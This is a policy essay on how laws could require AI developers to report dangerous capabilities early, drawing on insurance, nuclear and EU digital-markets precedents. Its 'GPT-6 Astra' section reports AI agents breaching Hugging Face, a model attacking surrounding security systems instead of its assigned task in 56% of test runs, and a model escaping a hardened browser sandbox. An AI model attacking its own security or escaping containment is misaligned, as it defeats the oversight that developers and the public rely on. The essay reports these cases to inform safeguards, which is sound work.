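One proposed scheme has three roles. Finders discover what a model can do, and include the developer, the testers it hires, government evaluators and independent researchers. A coordinator, preferably inside the U.S. government, collects their reports and sorts them by urgency. Defenders are those who can reduce the danger, such as a cybersecurity agency, another AI company or a firm that makes DNA to order. The law would require developers to report some findings, and other finders could report voluntarily.

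In one of their scenarios, a developer finds partway through a training run that its model has become much better at breaking into the systems that run critical infrastructure. It tells the coordinator, which passes the report to CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. CISA repeats the tests, is alarmed by the results and tells the National Security Council. The developer tightens its security, and agencies then use the model to find and fix weaknesses across several industries. A year later a hostile state builds a model of similar ability and achieves little with it.

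This warning differs from the one Pistillo and Stix want because the model in the scenario already has the dangerous ability when the developer files its report. The government gains the time before the model's release and before other developers can build one like it.

O'Brien and colleagues also explain why those who discover such capabilities often don't report them. Companies fear leaks and lawsuits. A tester who prompts a model until it works out nuclear secrets might commit a crime by receiving them, and confirming that a model's recipe for an illegal drug works requires making the drug. At the time, the government also had no obvious office to receive voluntary reports.

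### What to report and who may see it

In the scheme of Kolt and colleagues, the recipients depend on the kind of information.

| Category | Examples | Recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Development and deployment | Current and upcoming training runs; expected uses | Government only |
| Risks and harms | Safety test results; near misses; evidence of dangerous capabilities | Government, other developers, independent experts |
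| Mitigations | Safeguards; security standards; customer screening | Government, other developers, independent experts |

Developers receive information only if they also contribute it, which gives each company a reason to join. For cyber risks, the evidence to report includes signs that a model can find and exploit vulnerabilities, write malware, trick people into giving up access, break encryption or copy itself.

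The paper concedes that its categories overlap. In its biosecurity list, tests of a model's skill at designing biology experiments go only to governments, while the results of tests for biological risk also go to competitors and outside experts. A company that tests whether its model can design a dangerous experiment could reasonably file the result under either heading.

They also leave open when a developer should report. The report could be due a set number of days before release, or when a model reaches some level of capability. They think the second may be harder to define.

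Kolt and colleagues would let rivals see evidence of a dangerous capability, but Pistillo and Stix would send it only to a neutral institute, because news of a competitor's progress could make other companies rush and take less care. Restricting reports to the institute seems better for warning-level findings, because rivals who learn that a company's unfinished model is close to some ability also learn what is possible and roughly how soon. Sharing safeguards carries much less of this risk.

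### What has become of the schemes

The EU and three American states now require incident reports, the part of Kolt and colleagues' scheme that covers harm that has already happened. The United States came closest to requiring reports on upcoming training runs with the abandoned Commerce Department rule. Developers have made some progress on sharing information with each other. In 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, announced that its members had signed an agreement to exchange information on vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities.

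The clearinghouse depended on Congress, which has not created it. The mandatory reporting route ended when President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110. The complaint that employees had no protection if they spoke up is now partly out of date, because California's SB 53 protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks and the EU AI Office has a whistleblower channel.

The institutes that Pistillo and Stix wanted to receive these reports still exist in Britain and the United States, though both governments dropped "safety" from their names in 2025. Pistillo and Stix treated Article 52 as a duty to tell the Commission within two weeks of discovering a high-impact capability, and objected that even this was slow. The Commission's 2025 guidelines tie the duty to compute, so it covers less than they thought. They also preferred recipients with no power to punish, because companies speak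 more freely to them. The AI Office was an exception, so they suggested a firewall between its scientists and its enforcers. The office has been able to seek fines since August 2026, which makes a firewall more important now than when they proposed it.

### The Venice statement and later proposals

Some of the best-known AI scientists also support a formal warning level. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western experts, held a session in Venice in September 2024. *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024) lists the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao among the participants. The group wanted ways to enforce the red lines from an earlier meeting in Beijing. Those red lines ruled out systems that can replicate or improve themselves, seek power, deceive their creators,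 help to build weapons of mass destruction or conduct cyberattacks.

*AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, a statement published in Noema, calls for developers to demonstrate to their national authorities that the systems they develop or deploy will not cross red lines. This would put a greater burden on developers than a reporting scheme, since they would have to show that a model is safe as well as report unfavorable findings. The signatories also want early-warning thresholds, levels of capability "indicating that a model may cross or come close to crossing a red line". Pistillo and Stix took the idea of early warning from this statement, but chose specific skills over general levels because they thought skills gave a more precise signal.

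Hastings-Woodhouse considers a different setting, in which the U.S. government runs a single project to build AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Technical teams would report to the project's leaders every quarter, each time effective compute rose by a set amount, and whenever a model showed a capability on a fixed list. Effective compute counts improvements in algorithms as if they were extra operations. The reporting level would have to be well below the level at which work stops, and set very cautiously until better tests exist. For urgent findings, she suggests copying CRITIC, a system that carries intelligence warnings to the president. CRITIC cut delivery times from nine and a half hours to less than one hour in its first year.

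The buffer between the two levels helps only if someone tests the model while it is inside it. According to Hastings-Woodhouse, OpenAI's framework called for new tests at every doubling of effective compute, Anthropic's at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's at every sixfold increase. If a model needs three times as much effective compute to get from the warning level to the dangerous one, a company that tests at every doubling is certain to test it in between. Assuming the warning level is equally likely to fall anywhere between two tests, a company that tests at every fourfold increase would test the model in the buffer about 79% of the time, and one that tests at every sixfold increase about 61% of the time. In the remaining cases, the model would already have reached the dangerous level by the first test after it passed the warning level.

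Some proposals rely less on developers coming forward. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) recommends regular government interviews with employees of AI companies, a hotline staffed by specialists, and resident inspectors like those at nuclear plants. In one of its scenarios, worried employees know that a new system is dangerous but don't know whom to contact. Participants quoted in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, published by the United Nations telecommunications agency (ITU), called for international early-warning systems for the most advanced models. The 72-hour rule for evaluators in Anthropic's draft bill is narrower because it covers only imminent risks.

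### What the companies promise

Company frameworks often include internal warning tests, but their promises to tell governments mostly apply at the threshold itself.

In 2024, Anthropic committed to notify a relevant part of the U.S. government if a model needed stronger protections than its second safety level, ASL-2. The commitment may have covered some models just below the company's capability thresholds, because Anthropic could keep a model at ASL-2 only by attesting that the model was sufficiently far from them. Pistillo and Stix found it unclear when Anthropic would notify the government. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, so the 2024 wording is a poor guide to its current commitments.

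When Pistillo and Stix wrote, Google DeepMind was still exploring whether to alert "relevant stakeholder bodies". Under its firmer framework of February 2025, the company would aim to share information with government authorities if a model reached one of its critical capability levels and posed an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. A model that had only set off an early-warning test, or one with adequate safeguards, would not meet those conditions.

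OpenAI's original Preparedness Framework of 2023 did not provide for notifying governments, according to Pistillo and Stix. The company issued a second version in April 2025. When it applied the framework to GPT-6 Astra in August 2026, it announced that it would work with government agencies on testing but did not mention any standing commitment to notify them.

None of these promises gives a deadline, and their thresholds are often vague. Hastings-Woodhouse found in September 2025 that Anthropic had not defined the capabilities that would put a model at its fourth safety level, although it expected to reach that level within two years. xAI had named the tests it would use but not the scores that would trigger a response.

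### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's framework has a High level and a Critical level for cyber ability. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a broad goal. The company had treated its released models as High since February 2026.

In early August, several days of internal tests showed a large improvement in Astra, an unreleased OpenAI model. On the night of 6 August, the company concluded that it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level, and it announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its stricter security rules and promised to test the model with "relevant government agencies", which it did not name.

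The U.S. government knew at least part of this by 7 August. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes a White House official saying that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed the administration of their plans to delay the release". The official did not say when, and the remark mentions only the delay, so it doesn't establish that officials had seen the test results. The administration was still developing its process for evaluating models before release, and companies had many unanswered questions, including how long a review would take and who would have access to the models.

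On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level. In expert-led tests described in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the underlying computer. It also combined several operating system flaws to gain full control from an ordinary user account. The company limited the most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). OpenAI's leaders also said the company had been working closely with government partners to make sure they knew about Astra's cyber skills and could use them.

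Neither of OpenAI's two posts names any government the company informed. Any agency that tested Astra before release must have known about it. As a signatory of the EU's Code of Practice, OpenAI may also have sent the EU AI Office an updated framework, but that would be confidential.

The episode is some evidence that fast reporting is feasible. OpenAI went from a conclusion to a public statement in about a day, so a deadline of two weeks, or even 72 hours, would not have been hard to meet. It also shows how short a warning can be when a company waits until its top capability level to report, since only 25 days separated "cannot rule out" from confirmation. Under a scheme like that of Pistillo and Stix, reports would have started earlier, with simpler skills such as writing attacks for publicly known flaws. Astra scored 100% on OpenAI's benchmark for this skill, although the company suspected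 that some of the answers had been in its training data and built a newer test.

A capability list would not, however, have shown how often a model attacks security systems. After OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face in July, the company built a test of whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its assigned task. In runs without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so 56% of the time, while Astra, a later and more capable model, never did. Officials who received only capability reports would have worried about Astra and would not have learned about Sol's behavior. OpenAI itself had no such test until after the breach.

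### Objections and replies

Many of the experts whom O'Brien and colleagues interviewed thought that definitions of dangerous capabilities were too vague. Companies might then report everything to avoid liability, or report little because they doubted that the law's protections covered them. O'Brien and colleagues propose that a standards body agree on a common vocabulary and a way of ranking reports. Hastings-Woodhouse would go further and specify the exact capabilities and the tests for them. Fixed tests are clearer, but they go out of date, as Astra's perfect score shows. Somebody would have to replace them regularly, so a statute is a poor place to keep them.

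A precursory capability is necessary for the dangerous one but far from sufficient, so most reports from the early zones would be false alarms. Pistillo and Stix address this indirectly, since officials can use the zones to judge how seriously to take each report. As with mistaken compute notices, false alarms do little harm unless a report can delay a release, which would give companies good reason to dispute every report.

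Leaked test results could give attackers ideas and help competitors. Kolt and colleagues would give each recipient only the information it needs, so an incident report would leave out the model's architecture and training methods. They would also remove developers' names from some reports, though they admit that readers could sometimes guess the company from the tests it ran. Pistillo and Stix rely on security rules that become stricter with each zone.

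Strict secrecy does more harm as the danger grows, because a finding close to the red line could become a state secret just when power companies and hospitals need to prepare for it. Few of their staff have security clearance. Pistillo and Stix suggest borrowing the tearline from intelligence work, where an agency writes a shorter version of a report that leaves out sensitive details but tells partners enough to act. OpenAI did something similar with Astra. It published the model's level and a summary of the evidence, and was privately reporting two of the flaws Astra had found to the software's maintainers.

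**Overloaded agencies.** O'Brien and colleagues point to the American hotline for child abuse material, which has struggled to manage its reports. The likely number of AI reports depends on whether a developer reports each skill once or again for every new model, which Pistillo and Stix leave open. With five developers, four risks and ten precursory skills for each risk, officials would receive at most 200 reports in total if each developer reported each skill once. If developers reported every skill for every model and each trained four models a year, the total could reach 800 a year, or about 20 for each of the AI Office's 40 or so safety staff. Kolt and colleagues sensibly want governments to fund the recipients properly, but the people drafting a reporting rule don't control funding. Requiring a report only when a developer first finds a skill would help more.

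Kolt and colleagues warn that a duty to disclose test results may discourage companies from testing rigorously. They propose safe harbours, which would protect a company from legal liability for what it reports. Pistillo and Stix compare this to EU cartel law, under which the first company to confess with enough evidence can escape fines. These protections help a company that has already found something, but do little about one that avoids looking. To address that, a law would also have to require testing, as Hastings-Woodhouse would within her government project.

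### Whether any law requires such reports

No law in the EU or the United States appears to require a developer to tell a regulator when a test result reaches a warning level. The tier forecasts under the Code of Practice do not have to include any particular finding. The closest American duty is the quarterly summary of internal-use risks under the three state laws. A summary could include a warning-level result, perhaps three months after the tests, but the laws do not require it. The White House's voluntary system starts with a planned release, so it does not alert officials to a worrying result in the middle of training.

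## Writing a duty that starts before the threshold

A legislature that wants early notice has to decide what developers should measure, how sure they must be before they report, when the notice is due and who receives it. It also has to decide whether the notice triggers any other duty and how a developer can withdraw it. Laws on insurance, nuclear material and digital markets already cover some of these questions, and parts of their rules suit AI.

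### What to measure

Training compute is the easiest measure to forecast, but as training methods improve, models below a fixed threshold become more capable. *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026) cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. A developer could match this year's 10^25 FLOP model next year with 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP at the slow end of that range, or 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP at the fast end. The range is too wide for a legislature to schedule reductions in advance, so an official needs the power to lower a compute trigger at short notice.

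Spending is nearly as predictable, and accountants already track it, but chips get cheaper. If an hour on an H100 chip costs $2.50 and the chip runs at 40% utilisation, a $100 million threshold corresponds to about 5.7 × 10^25 FLOP. If the price halves, it corresponds to 1.1 × 10^26, so the law lets larger runs through just as each operation yields more capability. Spending works better as a check on a reported compute figure than as a threshold. At $2.50 an hour, 8 × 10^24 FLOP should cost about $14 million, so a company that reports that total but records $60 million of chip time for the model would need to explain the difference.

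Test results are the closest measure of the danger the law addresses, but developers can't plan them. A law can use compute to trigger an early notice that a large model is coming, and test results to trigger a later one about what the model can do.

### How sure the developer must be

Drafters can choose from at least four wordings. A developer might have to report when it knows that its model will meet the threshold, can reasonably foresee that it will, intends it to, or cannot rule it out.

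A hypothetical year shows how much the wording matters for compute. Developers plan 20 training runs. Four are planned to be well above the threshold, but because some runs fail, each has a 95% chance of passing it. Three others each have a 60% chance, three have a 20% chance and ten have a 3% chance. On average, 6.5 of the 20 will pass.

| Wording | Notices when the runs are planned | False alarms | Models that pass without early notice |
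|---|---|---|---|
| Knows (about 95%) | 4 | 0.2 | 2.7 |
| Reasonably likely (above 50%) | 7 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| At least a 10% chance | 10 | 3.8 | 0.3 |
| Cannot rule it out | 20 | 13.5 | 0 |

The last column somewhat overstates the loss, because a developer whose forecast rises during the run would have to report then. Even so, a 10% standard seems worthwhile if a notice has no heavy consequences, because it would produce about four false alarms a year and miss almost nothing. If a notice could delay a run, those false alarms would be a serious burden, and a 50% standard would be easier to defend.

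"Cannot rule it out" is a poor test for compute, because any developer with spare chips could extend a small run past the threshold. It suits dangerous capabilities better, because testers can show that a model has a skill much more easily than they can show that it lacks one. A developer that waited for certainty would therefore often report too late. OpenAI used this wording for GPT-6 Astra's cyber abilities, and the confirmation came 25 days later.

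Article 138 of Solvency II, the EU's insurance law, requires an insurer to inform its supervisor immediately when it observes that it no longer meets its main capital requirement, "or where there is a risk of non-compliance in the following three months" (*Non-Compliance with the Solvency Capital Requirement*, a page from EIOPA, the EU's insurance authority). The article doesn't say how large the risk must be. Read literally, it covers every insurer, since a bad enough market crash could push any of them below the requirement. This is workable for insurers and their supervisors because they deal with each other all the time and can work out what counts. AI developers and the AI Office have had little more than a year of such dealings, so an AI law should give a number for how large the risk must be.

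### A decision as the trigger

"Intends" seems the easiest wording to enforce, because companies write down their decisions. The nuclear precedent suggests otherwise.

States with comprehensive safeguards agreements must give the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) design information about new nuclear facilities. Code 3.1, part of a technical annex to these agreements, sets the deadline. The 1976 version normally required the information no later than 180 days before a facility first received nuclear material. In 1992, after inspectors uncovered Iraq's secret weapons programme, the agency's board adopted modified Code 3.1, which requires states to report as soon as they decide to build.

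Iran accepted the modified rule in 2003. In March 2007 it announced it was suspending the modified rule and returning to the 1976 one. The IAEA answered that a state can't change an agreed arrangement on its own. In September 2009 Iran told the agency about an enrichment plant it was already building at Fordow, near Qom. Iran said it had decided in the second half of 2007, after the suspension, to build the plant, and so was not yet obliged to report it. The agency held that the modified rule still applied, and it had satellite images that suggested work at the site had resumed in 2006. Iran accepted the modified rule again under the 2015 nuclear deal and stopped applying it in February 2021.

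Two problems from this dispute carry over to AI. The first is that the date of a decision is easy to contest, even for something as large as an enrichment plant. An AI company can move the date on paper by having its board approve a budget in February and a model in June. The second is that Iran could claim to suspend the modified rule because it was in an annex rather than the safeguards agreement itself. The AI Act has a milder version of this weakness, since the test of what a provider can "reasonably foresee" appears only in guidelines that do not bind providers. A drafter who wants a foresight test should put it in the statute.

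Other parts of the nuclear model don't carry over. A company can't suspend a law, and a regulator can fine a company, whereas the IAEA can't fine a state. Enrichment plants take years to build and are visible from space, while a training run can take weeks and looks from outside like any other work in a data centre. The data centre is the closer parallel to an enrichment plant, and the abandoned American rule did cover large clusters. A decision to build one gives officials a year or more of warning, although they learn nothing from it about the models the company will train there.

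### A fixed period or an event

A deadline can run from an event, such as the board's approval, or the law can fix how far ahead a developer must look. Solvency II requires insurers to look three months ahead and report at once. The abandoned American rule would have required companies to look six months ahead but report quarterly.

The earlier example of a 55-day run that passes 10^25 FLOP on day 49 shows the difference. Suppose day 0 is 1 March 2027. The company has had a plan for the run since early January, and its board approves the plan on day 0, which counts as the day the company knows the run will pass the threshold.

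| Trigger | What starts the duty | Notice due | Time before or after day 49 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned within six months, reported quarterly | A plan that exists on 15 January | 15 January | 94 days before |
| Risk of passing the threshold within three months, reported at once | The plan, once the crossing is three months away | 19 January | 90 days before |
| Expected, two weeks to report | Approval on day 0 | Day 14 | 35 days before |
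| Half the threshold, two weeks to report | 5 × 10^24 FLOP on day 25 | Day 39 | 10 days before |
| Reached, two weeks to report | 10^25 FLOP on day 49 | Day 63 | 14 days after |
| Test-based warning, two weeks to report | A test result | Unknown in advance | Unknown in advance |

The quarterly report looks best here only because the company made its plan in time to include it. If the company had drawn up the plan on 20 January, the run would first appear in the report of 15 April, on day 45, four days before the crossing. Under the three-month rule, the company would have to report on 20 January. A rolling period with immediate notice is therefore more reliable than fixed filing dates, although fixed dates are easier to check.

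A marker at half the threshold requires no forecast, because the company can read the total from its logs. It also covers companies that never meant to pass the full threshold. But the warning gets shorter as clusters grow. On 60,000 chips, the same run takes five and a half days and passes the halfway mark on day 3, so the notice is due on day 17, long after training ends. The notice based on approval, due on day 14, would also arrive too late if the board approved the run on the day it started.

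A drafter can fix this by requiring notice a set time before training begins, say 30 days. The speed of the cluster then makes no difference. However, a company that changes its plans late would have to delay its run. In the example, leaving the 6,000 chips idle for 30 days would cost about $10.8 million at $2.50 per chip-hour, although the company could probably use them for something else. An exception for late changes, with notice due within a day, would avoid most of that cost.

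The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2025/2* (2025) amends Solvency II, its insurance law, from 30 January 2027. Under the directive, an insurer's duty to report a likely breach of the minimum capital requirement (a lower floor than the main one) also covers risks it observes between regular reporting dates. An AI law could likewise give an engineer's interim forecast the same weight as the official estimate.

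Developers can give regulators longer and firmer notice about compute than insurers can about capital. A model passes a compute threshold because its developer keeps training it, whereas a market crash can push an insurer's capital below the requirement whatever its managers do. Capability thresholds are closer to the insurer's case, since the developer monitors a measure that it doesn't control.

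### Why a test-based warning has no date

A warning based on test results depends on when the model acquires a skill, when somebody tests for it, and how well the test works. Of these, the developer can plan only the testing.

Suppose the company in the example tests its model every ten days for the ability to break into a small practice network. If the model acquires the skill on day 23, the company finds it in the test on day 30 and must report by day 44, five days before training reaches the compute threshold. If the skill appears on day 52, during post-training, the company finds it in the final test on day 55 and must report by day 69. If the model never acquires the skill, the company has nothing to report.

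In a worse case, the model has the skill on day 23 but the tests miss it. Months later, a customer gives the released model better tools and it breaks into a network on the first try. The notice period then starts long after the danger did, and the developer has broken no rule. Barnett argues more generally that nobody knows before training what capabilities a system will have, and that people may recognise a threshold only after they have passed it. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to be able to halt AI development, and he concludes that governments should act early. People can accept his reason without sharing that conclusion.

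A law can set dates for the tests instead. With tests every ten days and two weeks to report, officials will hear of a skill within 24 days after it appears, as long as the test detects it. Cutting the reporting period to 72 hours reduces that to 13 days. Reducing it much further would require more frequent tests, which take more money and staff time. The law should also require new tests when the developer gives the model new tools or more time to work on each problem, because either can reveal skills that earlier tests missed.

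### Who receives the notice

Pistillo and Stix suggest a firewall between scientists and enforcers. It could work by sending every notice to the regulator but letting the technical staff see it first. The law could also bar the regulator from using a forecast against a company merely because it turned out wrong. Late or false notices would still be punishable.

Deciding who else may see the notice is harder. From January 2027, if an insurer's home supervisor identifies a risk of a capital breach within the next three months, it will have to tell its counterpart in any other member state where the insurer does significant business. An equivalent AI rule would require the regulator to pass a notice on to the cybersecurity or health agency that would have to prepare. Without such a rule, officials who worry about trade secrets will tend to keep notices to themselves. Barnett goes further and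 suggests that the United States and China exchange information about their data centres and the capabilities of their internal models. Drafters should settle whether notices may go abroad, because companies will ask before they file the first one.

Publication needs its own rule. The EU's amendments to Solvency II let EIOPA publish supervisory findings, but EIOPA must warn an insurer before naming it, give it time to comment, and omit the name if publication would cause disproportionate damage. An AI regulator that must publish a list of models could use the same procedure, which would give it less reason to publish nothing.

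### What the notice sets off

A notice can simply inform officials, or it can also trigger other duties. Companies have a stronger reason to delay a notice that has heavier consequences.

Under Solvency II, an insurer at risk of breaching its main capital requirement within the next three months only has to inform its supervisor. Once it observes an actual breach, it has two months to submit a recovery plan and normally six months to restore its capital. But according to EIOPA's *Supervisory statement on supervisory practices and expectations*, supervisors can and should act at least from the time the three-month risk is observed.

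The European Union has decided that this is too slow for the minimum requirement. Under the amended Article 139, an insurer will have one month from observing a breach, or a risk of one, to submit a plan for restoring its capital. An early warning triggers more duties the closer a firm is to collapse. An AI law could copy this by attaching few duties to a compute notice and more to a finding that a model is close to a dangerous capability. For example, that finding could require the developer to tighten security before training continues.

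The Digital Markets Act requires notice only after a company meets its thresholds, which include 45 million monthly users in the EU. The company then has two months to notify the Commission, and it may argue that it should be exempt anyway. The Commission normally has 45 working days to designate it, and the main duties begin six months after that. Late notice does little harm there, because a company generally has to meet the user thresholds for three years in a row, so large platforms are easy to identify in advance, and regulators can still act on a platform two months later. If an AI developer publishes a model's weights in that time, the release can't be reversed.

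The AI Act has already adopted the Digital Markets Act's right to rebut the presumption. The Digital Markets Act gives companies more certainty, because its duties start from a decision the company has received. Under the AI Act, the duties start when the model meets the condition, and paragraph 46 of the European Commission's guidelines applies that date even to a provider that never notified. The AI Act's rule is better for AI, because a developer could otherwise release and profit from a model before the duties began.

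An early notice should therefore trigger only duties that waste little effort or money if the plan changes, such as naming a contact, keeping the training logs and answering questions. A full risk assessment should wait at least until the run begins.

### Withdrawing a notice

Developers may cancel a training run after notifying the regulator, and without a legal procedure for withdrawing the notification, the regulator will be left with records of runs that never took place. Neither Article 52 of the AI Act nor Article 138 of Solvency II describes such a procedure. Insurers hardly need one, because supervisors see their capital figures every quarter, but a regulator sees a developer's compute figures only if the developer sends them.

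A short form would be enough for the developer to state that it has stopped or reduced the run, how much compute it has used so far, and whether it is keeping the weights. The last item matters most, because the compute behind reused weights counts towards a new model's total but doesn't appear in its budget. If the withdrawal records that the weights were saved, officials have a reason to ask about them.

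A company's promise to delete the weights would not be enough. Barnett calls verified deletion an unsolved problem, because training leaves many copies on many chips. He is writing about rival states that distrust each other, and a regulator that can fine a company for lying needs less proof. Even so, the regulator should treat a reported deletion as an unverified claim, keep the original notice on file, and require a new notice if the project resumes.

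### Splitting runs

Any threshold gives companies a reason to divide their work. A company could train two models with 6 × 10^24 FLOP each, both below the threshold, then merge their weights for a total of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. It could also hand the second half of the training to a contractor or a sister company, or spread one model over several small clusters. Barnett discusses this last method, distributed training, as a way to avoid limits on cluster size.

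The European Commission's guidelines close part of this gap, because they count merged weights and later training, including training that a contractor does for the provider. But the company can still say that it decided to merge the two models only on the last day, and its two weeks start then.

Officials can look for signs that a developer has split its training to stay below the threshold, such as runs of similar size and design that end just below it within a few weeks of each other, or a contractor whose only customer is the developer. Article 13 of the Digital Markets Act forbids companies to divide their services to stay under its thresholds. An AI law could adopt a similar rule and add a presumption that training runs with the same architecture, started within six months of each other by the same group of companies, form a single project. A company training two separate models could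 rebut this presumption by showing its plans.

### Keeping plans vague

A company that never writes down a training run's total compute can claim that it never knew the figure. It might approve chips each quarter without naming the model they are for, or approve a run one stage at a time and always continue to the next. The signs are gaps in its records, such as a reservation of 6,000 chips for 55 days with no compute estimate, or forecasts that stop just before the total reaches 10^25 floating-point operations.

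The law could fix this by requiring an estimate, signed by a named manager, before any run above 10^24 FLOP. It could also treat a company that made no estimate as knowing what a competent estimate would have shown. This would be stricter than the AI Act, where only the guidelines call for an estimate, and the burden would be heaviest for small developers. But an estimate takes an engineer a few hours, and a run of 10^24 FLOP already costs more than a million dollars at the prices used above.

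Dated filings also help. If every developer above a certain size must state each quarter whether it plans a run above the threshold, failing to answer is itself a violation, and a false "no" is easier to prove than a late notice.

### Notifying everything

Cautious lawyers may prefer to report every run. A developer that files for all its runs above 10^24 FLOP will never be late, but its important notice will look like all the others. Officials can spot over-reporting when a company withdraws most of its notices or when the texts differ only in the date.

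Over-reporting does modest harm under a compute threshold because few companies train at this scale. In the hypothetical year above, even the loosest wording led to 20 notices. Over-reporting matters more for capability findings, since one model can yield dozens of minor results.

In insurance, a report of a likely breach brings closer supervision, which discourages careless filing. An AI notice that triggers no response lacks this deterrent. A penalty for careless notices would push companies back towards silence, so a drafter can instead require each notice to give the probability that the model will pass the threshold and the expected date. The regulator could then compare these estimates with what happens. If a company gives 60% in ten notices and only one model passes, officials would have reason to discount the same figure in the eleventh. Companies could report low-probability runs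 in a single yearly list.

### Stopping just short of the line

A company does not automatically have to notify the AI Office about a model trained with 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP, although the model is practically the same as one trained with 10^25. If several companies report totals between 9 and 10 × 10^24, or a company stops a run while its own tests still show steady improvement, the threshold is probably influencing their decisions.

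Training a smaller model to avoid extra duties is legal and isn't necessarily evasion. It would be a good result if the threshold measured danger well. But compute measures danger only loosely, and a company can make up for a smaller training run in other ways. As Barnett notes, developers can let a finished model work longer on each problem, which makes it more capable without adding training compute.

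The best remedy is to set the threshold for notice well below the threshold for the heavier duties. If developers must report at 5 × 10^24 FLOP but owe the heavier duties only above 10^25, a developer that stops at 9.9 × 10^24 must still report the model. To avoid the notice as well, it would have to train with about half the compute, which is a real sacrifice. The regulator would receive more notices, and would need the power to place an unusually capable model in the stricter class regardless of its compute, as the Commission already can.

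The law could also require companies that plan to stay below the threshold to declare a compute ceiling. American nuclear regulation works this way, as Pistillo and Stix point out in another context. An applicant proposes a reactor's maximum power level before it gets a permit, and the licence then fixes that level. A developer could declare that a model will not exceed 9 × 10^24 FLOP, including all later training, and would have to notify officials before raising the figure. Officials would learn of a change of plan from that notice, and wouldn't have to reconstruct afterwards when the company first knew it would cross the threshold.
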